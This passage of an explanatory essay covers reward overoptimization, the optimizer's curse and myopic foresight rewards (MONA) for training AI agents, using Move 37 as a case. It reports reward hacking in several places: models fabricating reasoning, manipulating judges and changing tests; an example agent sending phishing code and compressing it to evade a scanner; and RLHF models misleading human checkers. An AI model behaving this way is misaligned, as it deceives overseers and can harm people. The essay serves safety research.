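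Thrun and Schwartz expected less trouble in games, where often only a few moves are good. But van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found overestimates in all 49 Atari games they tested. They studied DQN, which trains a deep neural network to play from the pixels on the screen, and compared the network's estimates of future reward with the discounted reward that the trained agent collected. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's score fell as its estimates rose sharply.

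Their remedy was to separate choosing an action from evaluating it, an idea that van Hasselt had introduced in *Double Q-learning* in 2010. That method keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. When A is updating, the target is

r + γ × Q_B(s′, the action with the highest Q_A).

A may have picked the action because it overestimated its value, but B's error is independent of that choice, so B's estimate for the chosen action is right on average. But the chosen action isn't always the best one, which means the method can underestimate the value of the best action.

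DQN already kept an older copy of its network. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used the current network to choose the action and the older copy to evaluate it, and called the result Double DQN. The table gives median scores over the 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes of play | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Up to 30 minutes, from positions in human games | 47.5% | 88.4% |

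Further tuning raised the last figure to 116.7%. The change did not help in every game. In the five-minute test, the score in Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but in Centipede it fell from 63% to 21%. DQN had played Pong perfectly even though it slightly overestimated values.

An older copy of a network still has many of the same errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions instead, though the two shared some layers. Their algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it in 47 of 57 games.

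MONA avoids this build-up because an overestimate at one step never enters the reward for the step before. But an overseer can reintroduce some of it by imagining several continuations and basing the forecast on the one that looks best. If a step leaves ten equally good continuations, the forecast will be about 1.54σ too high, compared with 0.56σ for a step that leaves two. The overseer would then favour steps that keep many options open, even when the extra options add no value.

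### Fresh noise and repeated errors

Random errors do less harm if the overseer makes a new one each time it scores an action. Suppose an agent can check a result before using it, which is worth 0.6, or confidently assert it without checking, which is worth 0.5. One overseer's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. A second overseer's scores have random errors with the same standard deviation, but it also overrates confident assertions by 0.15. The table shows how often each overseer's average score is higher for the unchecked assertion.

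| Scores per action | Random errors only | Random errors and a bias of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 88% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

More training corrects the first judge's mistakes but makes the second judge's mistakes more certain, so a systematic error of 0.15 is worse here than random errors twice as large.

Noise averages out only if the error varies from one score to the next. A fixed scoring model without random sampling always gives the same text the same score, so scoring it again reveals nothing about the error. But an agent rarely writes exactly the same step twice, and what it learns from one step also affects similar ones, so errors unrelated to any recognisable feature of a step still largely cancel. Training does, however, reinforce errors that accompany features the agent can easily reproduce, such as a confident tone.

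In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis about which errors training reinforces first. A single score stands for many qualities, so very different outputs can earn the same reward, and optimization favours the ones that are easiest to produce. They describe models that first exploit length, politeness or formatting, then progress to fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge and, in agents, changing the tests. The hypothesis organises many separate findings, but an agent with access to its tests may skip the earlier stages.

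### When more optimization lowers the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a designer can optimize a learned reward before the results get worse. Collecting human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and using reinforcement learning with PPO.

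They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of

log(new probability / original probability).

For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score closely followed

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The original policy's average score is set to zero. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, choosing from about 150 responses raises the gold score to its peak of 0.8. Choosing from 22,000 lowers it to 0.6, although the winning response has a higher proxy score than before. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

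Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less than the proxy score. The researchers also caution that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, so the curves might not hold for more capable models.

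*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Step scorers show signs of the same pattern. In the web-shopping experiments described earlier, agents using some scorers did worse when their search considered more actions. However, Xi and colleagues tested too few search widths to fit a curve.

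#### Errors with heavy tails

A common safeguard is to penalise KL divergence to keep the agent close to its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

Suppose errors are unrelated to true quality and exceed x with probability 1/x². An agent could produce outputs with errors above 10,000 one time in 100 and otherwise act as before. This adds at least about 100 to its average reward. The original policy produced such outputs with a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the KL divergence is at most

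0.01 × log(100,000,000) ≈ 0.18.

A more extreme policy produces outputs with errors above 100 million one time in 10,000. This adds about 10,000 to the reward, with a KL divergence below 0.004. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL penalty shrinks and true quality does not change. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they can add at most σ√(2K) to the reward at a KL divergence of K, or 0.6σ at K = 0.18.

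Kwa and colleagues examined existing reward models and found that their errors looked light-tailed, but warned that the errors of future rewards might not be. A foresight reward on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 avoids this particular failure, since no forecast can be wrong by more than 1. Scores without a fixed range, such as those based on the ratio of two models' probabilities, lack this protection.

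#### How much data a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which responses have bell-curve rewards. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

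√(the smaller of log M and K).

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes information, while a larger one risks over-optimizing the proxy.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score. These peaks rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

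If the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data raises the gain by only 40% over this range. Collecting more labels is then an inefficient way to make strong optimization safe. The experiment used whole responses and a model in place of people, so the figures may differ for an overseer's forecasts of single steps.

### Shrinking forecasts towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to adjust each estimate using what one knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of a certain kind of step have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ. This is the prior. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the expected true value after seeing a forecast f is

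μ + w × (f − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the forecasts are perfect, w is 1 and the formula leaves them unchanged. When the errors are as large as the real differences between steps, w is 0.5 and the formula moves each forecast halfway to the mean. For example, if the mean is 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.7.

If the prior and error sizes are right, the adjusted forecast is correct on average even for the highest-scoring step. This is because it is already the expected value given all the forecasts, and choosing the highest adds no information.

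Shrinkage preserves the ranking of the forecasts if μ and w are the same for every step, but it can change the ranking when some forecasts are less reliable than others. In this example, μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.2.

| Step | Forecast | σ | w | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Unusual | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

Different priors can have the same effect. Suppose w is 0.5 throughout, small fixes are usually worth 0.6 and complete rewrites are usually worth 0.3. A rewrite with a forecast of 0.8 drops to 0.55, so it ranks below a small fix with a forecast of 0.6, which stays at 0.6.

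The MONA objective adds the forecast to an immediate reward that needs no adjustment, so adjusting forecasts can change which action scores highest even if the forecasts keep their order. In the bug-fixing example, the script scored 0 + 0.8 and the patch 0.3 + 0.2. With μ at 0.5 and w at 0.4 for both, the forecasts become 0.62 and 0.38, and the patch now wins by 0.68 to 0.62. The patch is the right choice if the forecasts are that unreliable, but a designer who sets w too low would push the agent back towards immediate rewards.

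The designer also needs a prior and an estimate of σ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from 2007 both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole group of options. For σ, a designer might ask a judge the same question several times, but the spread of its answers measures only random error. If the judge overrates every confident assertion by 0.15, shrinkage with w = 0.5 still leaves an error of 0.075. Correcting that error requires audited examples of that kind of step.

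### Second opinions, early stopping and limits on change

Double estimation corrects the estimated value of the chosen action but doesn't improve the choice. A designer could have one judge pick the best of ten proposed steps and use a second judge's forecast for that step as the reward. This removes the overestimate that comes from picking the highest forecast if the judges' errors are independent, which is rarely true of two language models.

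Whether the double estimate of the best available action's value is more accurate than a single judge's highest forecast depends on how much the actions differ. If two actions are equally good, the single judge's highest forecast is 0.56σ too high on average, while the double estimate is correct. If they differ by σ, the single judge's is only 0.20σ too high on average, and the double estimate is 0.24σ too low. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in randomized experiments, such as tests of several versions of a web page. The unadjusted estimate worked best when the versions differed greatly, and cross-fitting, which chooses with one part of the data and evaluates with another, worked best when they were similar.

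When training a myopic agent, averaging the two judges will usually be more useful than separating them. If their errors are independent and equal in size, averaging reduces σ by about 30% and so ranks the actions better. A separate judge is more useful for checking how good the chosen steps really are.

To use early stopping, the designer has to measure true quality during training, with audits that play no part in the reward, and stop when quality begins to fall. But if the designer audits ten versions of the agent and keeps the best, the optimizer's curse applies to the audits. The best version's result may be too high by as much as 1.54 standard deviations of the audit error, on average. Auditing that version again on new tasks gives an unbiased estimate.

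A KL penalty has a similar effect without requiring anyone to notice the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with the penalty gave no measurably better gold score at a given KL divergence than training without it and stopping at that divergence, although they thought this might depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach similar results, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

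The KL divergence also doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. Raising the probability of one bad step from 1% to 90% adds about 3.8 nats, roughly as much as choosing the best of 150 responses. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary improvement can therefore also allow a hack that takes only a few steps.

Unlike these limits, retraining the scorer on the agent's latest work can correct it. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They derived this estimate from their curves without testing it, and assumed that each new proxy would be as good as the first.

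## Actions the overseer cannot foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37

Shrinking an uncertain forecast towards the average guards against overrated steps, but it also lowers the score of an unusual step that really is excellent. The standard example is Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, it played a move that hardly any human would have chosen.

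### How experts and later programs judged the move

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this closer to the edge than AlphaGo did. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a commentary on the match, the author reports first taking Move 37 for a beginner's move that let Lee secure the whole right side.

Google DeepMind says Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. According to a Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated this figure as the chance that a player would select the move. The figure therefore measures how likely people were to choose the move, not how good it was.

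Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, briefly took the stone off his demonstration board, as if AlphaGo's move had been entered wrongly. The next day he said he still didn't really understand how the move worked, according to a textbook chapter from Manning. Fan Hui, a professional who had spent months helping the AlphaGo team, took about ten seconds to see how it connected with the other stones. Lee thought for 12 to 15 minutes, depending on the account, before replying. After losing, he said he had never felt ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

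Later programs rate the move as good but not decisive. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program, would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo's main developer says in an online discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, that a recent version of the program gives the move a probability of about 25% before it searches. But its evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, and both players had other options that were about equally good. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, which, if correct, means that one of the best players in the world misjudged his own position.

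The move has kept its reputation despite these analyses. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still presents it as the single play that demonstrated the potential of AI.

### Would a foresight reward have taught it?

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made Move 37 "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve, because the foresight behind it surprised people. An agent earns a foresight reward only for benefits the overseer expects, and nobody expected the benefits of Move 37.

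The same limit on what the agent can learn also blocks some hacks. In one example from the MONA paper, an agent has to earn money using a computer and discovers that it can send phishing emails containing malicious code, but a scanner catches the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives no extra reward for compression, because compressed code does not look more useful to the overseer. Move 37 and the compression can look alike to an overseer because neither has a visible purpose.

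Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was too hard for experts to understand once they had seen it. In the video of the match, Lee returns to the board and thinks hard instead of treating the move as a mistake, and the commentators find it unusual but seem to understand it. Lindner expected that a human expert would have rated the move low. Filan agreed that a strong amateur would have, but thought that a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate the move before scoring it.

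However, for a MONA agent to learn Move 37, the overseer must prefer it, not just tolerate it. If the overseer gives Move 37 a 50% chance of winning and a conventional move 52%, the agent learns the conventional move, even though the overseer never thought Move 37 was a mistake. Filan conceded that the experts did not see why Move 37 should be the best move. But if KataGo's developer is right that other moves were about equally good, an agent that never learned Move 37 would have lost very little. The case is therefore weaker evidence that foresight rewards hurt performance than its fame suggests.

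### Proposing an action and evaluating it

People can fail to foresee an action for different reasons, and a foresight reward copes with some of them much better than others.

An action that nobody would propose may still be easy to recognise as good. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea that he would not have come up with himself. *what was so great about move 37* mentions OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It gave early resources to supporting characters, a strategy that human players had not favoured but that is simple to understand.

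The agent has to try these actions before anyone can score them. If an agent starts by imitating people and plays a move with probability 1 in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of trying it at least once in 10,000 visits to the position. Foresight rewards share this problem with full-horizon training.

Other actions look bad at first but make sense after some look-ahead. Filan's examples are opening moves that programs introduced. A human thinks of a strong reply, the program answers it in a way the human had not considered, and after this happens a few times the human sees that the opening was sound. Filan thought ten moves of look-ahead were often enough, in a game of about 200. An overseer can evaluate such an action by asking the agent how it would answer each objection. The overseer's score is still a forecast if it comes from reading the line of play and judging the resulting position, but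 not if the agent plays to the end and the result sets the score.

The hardest actions are those that nobody can evaluate even after looking several steps ahead. According to KataGo's developer, the possible continuations after Move 37 were uncomplicated, but it was hard to judge whether the resulting positions would turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. Players make that judgment mostly by intuition, and looking ten moves ahead would not have settled it.

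Professionals may now have better intuition for such positions because they practise with strong programs. Overseers can safely learn from results in this way only in domains like Go, where a hack cannot win.

### Filan's proposed experiment

Filan suggested measuring how much better than its overseer a myopic agent can become. A researcher would take a program that plays Go like a 5-dan amateur, who is strong but much weaker than a professional, and use its estimates of the position as foresight rewards for the agent. Filan also considered giving the amateur program some look-ahead. Lindner called it a great proposal and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist. Filan thought a graduate student could do it with donated computing power.

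Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but a much older one in backgammon comes close. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) describes a program that played the game out many times after each legal move, with a base player making all the later moves, and chose the move with the best average result. This reduced the base player's error rate by as much as a factor of five or more, for base players ranging from a random one to TD-Gammon, one of the strongest backgammon programs of the time. The method is one round of the policy improvement described in the section on Camera Dropbox, and the result shows how much an agent can gain from accurate forecasts of how the game would go if a weaker player continued it.

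But Tesauro and Galperin measured those values by playing the games out, whereas Filan's amateur would only estimate them. At Move 37, the board had 36 stones and over 300 empty points. With so many moves to choose from, the optimizer's curse would be strong, and the agent would also learn to make any shape that the amateur always overrates. It might then play worse than the amateur, who also thinks ahead before choosing.

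Researchers could separate these effects by training two agents, one on the amateur program's estimates and the other on how often that program wins when it plays both sides to the end of the game. The difference in strength between the agents would show how much the program's errors of judgment weaken an agent trained on its estimates. Researchers would learn little about safety from this experiment, because Go has no reward hacks for foresight to prevent.

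### Choosing between a familiar step and an uncertain one

An overseer who is unsure about a step can account for that uncertainty when scoring it. Suppose an agent has two options with no immediate reward. The forecast for A, a familiar step, is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The forecast for B, an unusual step, is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The table compares four rules for scoring them. The third uses the shrinkage formula from the previous section, with a prior mean of 0.50 and a prior standard deviation of 0.10.

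| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.40 | A |
| Shrinkage to the prior | 0.58 | 0.52 | A |
| No score if the standard deviation is above 0.10 | 0.60 | None yet | A, until there is more evidence about B |

Under the second rule, the choice depends on how many standard deviations the overseer subtracts. A and B both score 0.58 when it subtracts 0.4 standard deviations, and A scores higher when it subtracts more. Under the shrinkage rule, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so B keeps only a tenth of its lead over the prior mean.

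To see how much value each rule loses, suppose that every step like B is either a discovery worth 1.0 or a hack whose true value is 0.4. If half are discoveries, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.30, which matches the forecast. B's score after shrinkage, 0.52, matches a more sceptical assumption that only a fifth are discoveries (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52). The next table shows the average true value of 100 choices between A and B under each assumption, if A is always worth 0.60.

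| What the agent does | Half are discoveries | A fifth are discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Takes B | 0.70, with 50 hacks accepted | 0.52, with 80 hacks accepted |
| Takes A | 0.60, with 50 discoveries lost | 0.60, with 20 discoveries lost |
| Waits for an investigation of B | 0.80, minus its cost | 0.68, minus its cost |

B has the higher expected value if more than a third of such steps are discoveries. If the hacks are damaging enough to be worth −1 instead of 0.4, more than 80% of the steps must be discoveries. The overseer therefore needs to know how often unusual steps turn out well and how bad the failures are, and it can't learn either from a standard deviation alone.

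Investigating does best in both columns if, as the figures assume, it always gets the right answer. If only a fifth of cases are discoveries and half the hacks also fool the investigators, the average for investigating falls to 0.60, which is no better than always taking A, even if the investigation used no resources.

### Ensembles of scorers

The rules above need an estimate of the overseer's uncertainty. Designers often get this from an ensemble, a group of scoring models trained separately on the same task. If their scores for a step differ, the designer treats the step's score as uncertain.

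The comparisons of language models described earlier give a reason for caution, since even models from different companies often make the same mistake. Older experiments with ensembles of reward models had already shown both the benefit of ensembles and this limit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' set-up to test two scoring rules, the lowest score in the ensemble and the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, these rules nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

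Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their models differed in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in their final training. Even with separate pretraining, some hacks survived because every model made similar errors.

Suppose five scorers rate B at 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so a pessimistic rule that subtracts one from the other cuts B to 0.40. If the same scorers all rate a well-disguised hack at 0.9, the standard deviation is zero and the hack keeps its 0.9. Scorers disagree mostly about steps that are unfamiliar or controversial, so the rule misses a hack that appeals to all of them. Move 37 would probably have divided a panel of professionals in 2016, and the rule would have lowered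 its score for that reason.

### Agents that assume the worst

Pessimism can also be part of the agent instead of the score. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that keeps many possible models of the world, each with a probability based on what it has seen. It plans as follows:

1. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined probability passes a threshold.
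2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models.
3. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest, and sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person, act instead.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new plan is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 under all of them. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the new plan. With a threshold of 0.95, it also considers the third and picks the familiar plan.

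Cohen and Hutter proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. The agent's performance also comes to at least match its mentor's, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The proof is for an agent with far more computing power than any real one. A drawback is that the agent will also very probably not cause good events of a kind that has never happened before.

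Filan described a related method in which the agent maximizes reward only among actions that a human would take with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were 1 in 1,000, the agent could never have played Move 37. He also mentioned quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as agents that stop short of maximizing. The standard version picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary actions. If it picks from the top 1% of human-like play, no move can be more than 100 times as likely as it is in human-like play, so Move 37 would have at most a 1% chance.

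Filan thought MONA would probably outperform most of the conservative methods, but that quantilizers might outperform MONA. Lindner saw no clear winner between MONA and quantilizers, since each has a setting that trades safety for performance, and he wanted someone to compare them in practice. He also suggested combining the approaches, so that an agent would treat the untrusted reward conservatively and get its foresight from an overseer.

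### Judges that abstain

A judge can also decline to score an uncertain step and pass it on. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a system in which a cheap language model compares two answers and estimates its confidence. If that confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. They set the thresholds using human judgments, so that the verdicts agree with people at a rate the designer chooses. On a difficult set of chatbot answers, the system guaranteed over 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases.

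The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so it does not help with actions that people cannot evaluate. It also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set the thresholds, but an agent in training keeps producing new kinds of steps.

Designers also have to decide what the agent learns from a step that has no score. Recording a zero would discourage the step as strongly as a bad rating. When the trainer gave no feedback, TAMER learned nothing from that interval, which leaves the agent free to try a step again later if it might be valuable. But if unclear steps are never penalised, an agent whose bad steps are hard to assess does better than one whose bad steps are obvious. Giving unclear steps a low provisional score, and revising it once somebody has studied them, would reduce the incentive to take steps that are hard to assess. Studying a step takes effort, so it makes most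 sense for steps that could matter a great deal.

### Letting the agent explain itself

The agent may know something about its action that the overseer doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to be able to invent strategies and explain to people why they would work. The overseer could then reward many actions that look pointless at first. But the agent earns the reward by convincing the overseer, whether or not its reasons are good, and this creates the risk of single-step hacks mentioned earlier.

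Move 37 shows that a good move can be hard to justify. KataGo's developer doubted that anyone could usefully explain Move 37 in words, since it depends on an overall feeling for which positions are better. Any short explanation would be more likely to stop people asking questions than to help them understand. If an agent had to justify such a move to earn its reward, training would favour whatever justifications satisfied people, and these could support a bad move just as well.

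In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the answers no more correct, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. Forecasts of an action's later value should be even harder to check than these answers to single tasks.

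Some explanations are easier to check than others. If an agent claims that an opening works because the agent has an answer to the obvious reply, the overseer can examine that answer, but the overseer has to trust the agent if it claims only that the resulting position feels better. A designer could therefore let only concrete, checkable claims raise a score.

Another option is to have a second model argue against the step. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, one person worried that training would produce actions that look good to the judges but aren't useful. Another proposed having two models debate which of two steps is better until a human rater is convinced. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, and its verdicts would train the scorer that supplies the foresight reward. The rater would also have to prefer several understandable steps to one unexplained leap,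 even a correct one. The designer would therefore knowingly give up a move like Move 37 for a slightly weaker one that the rater could follow.
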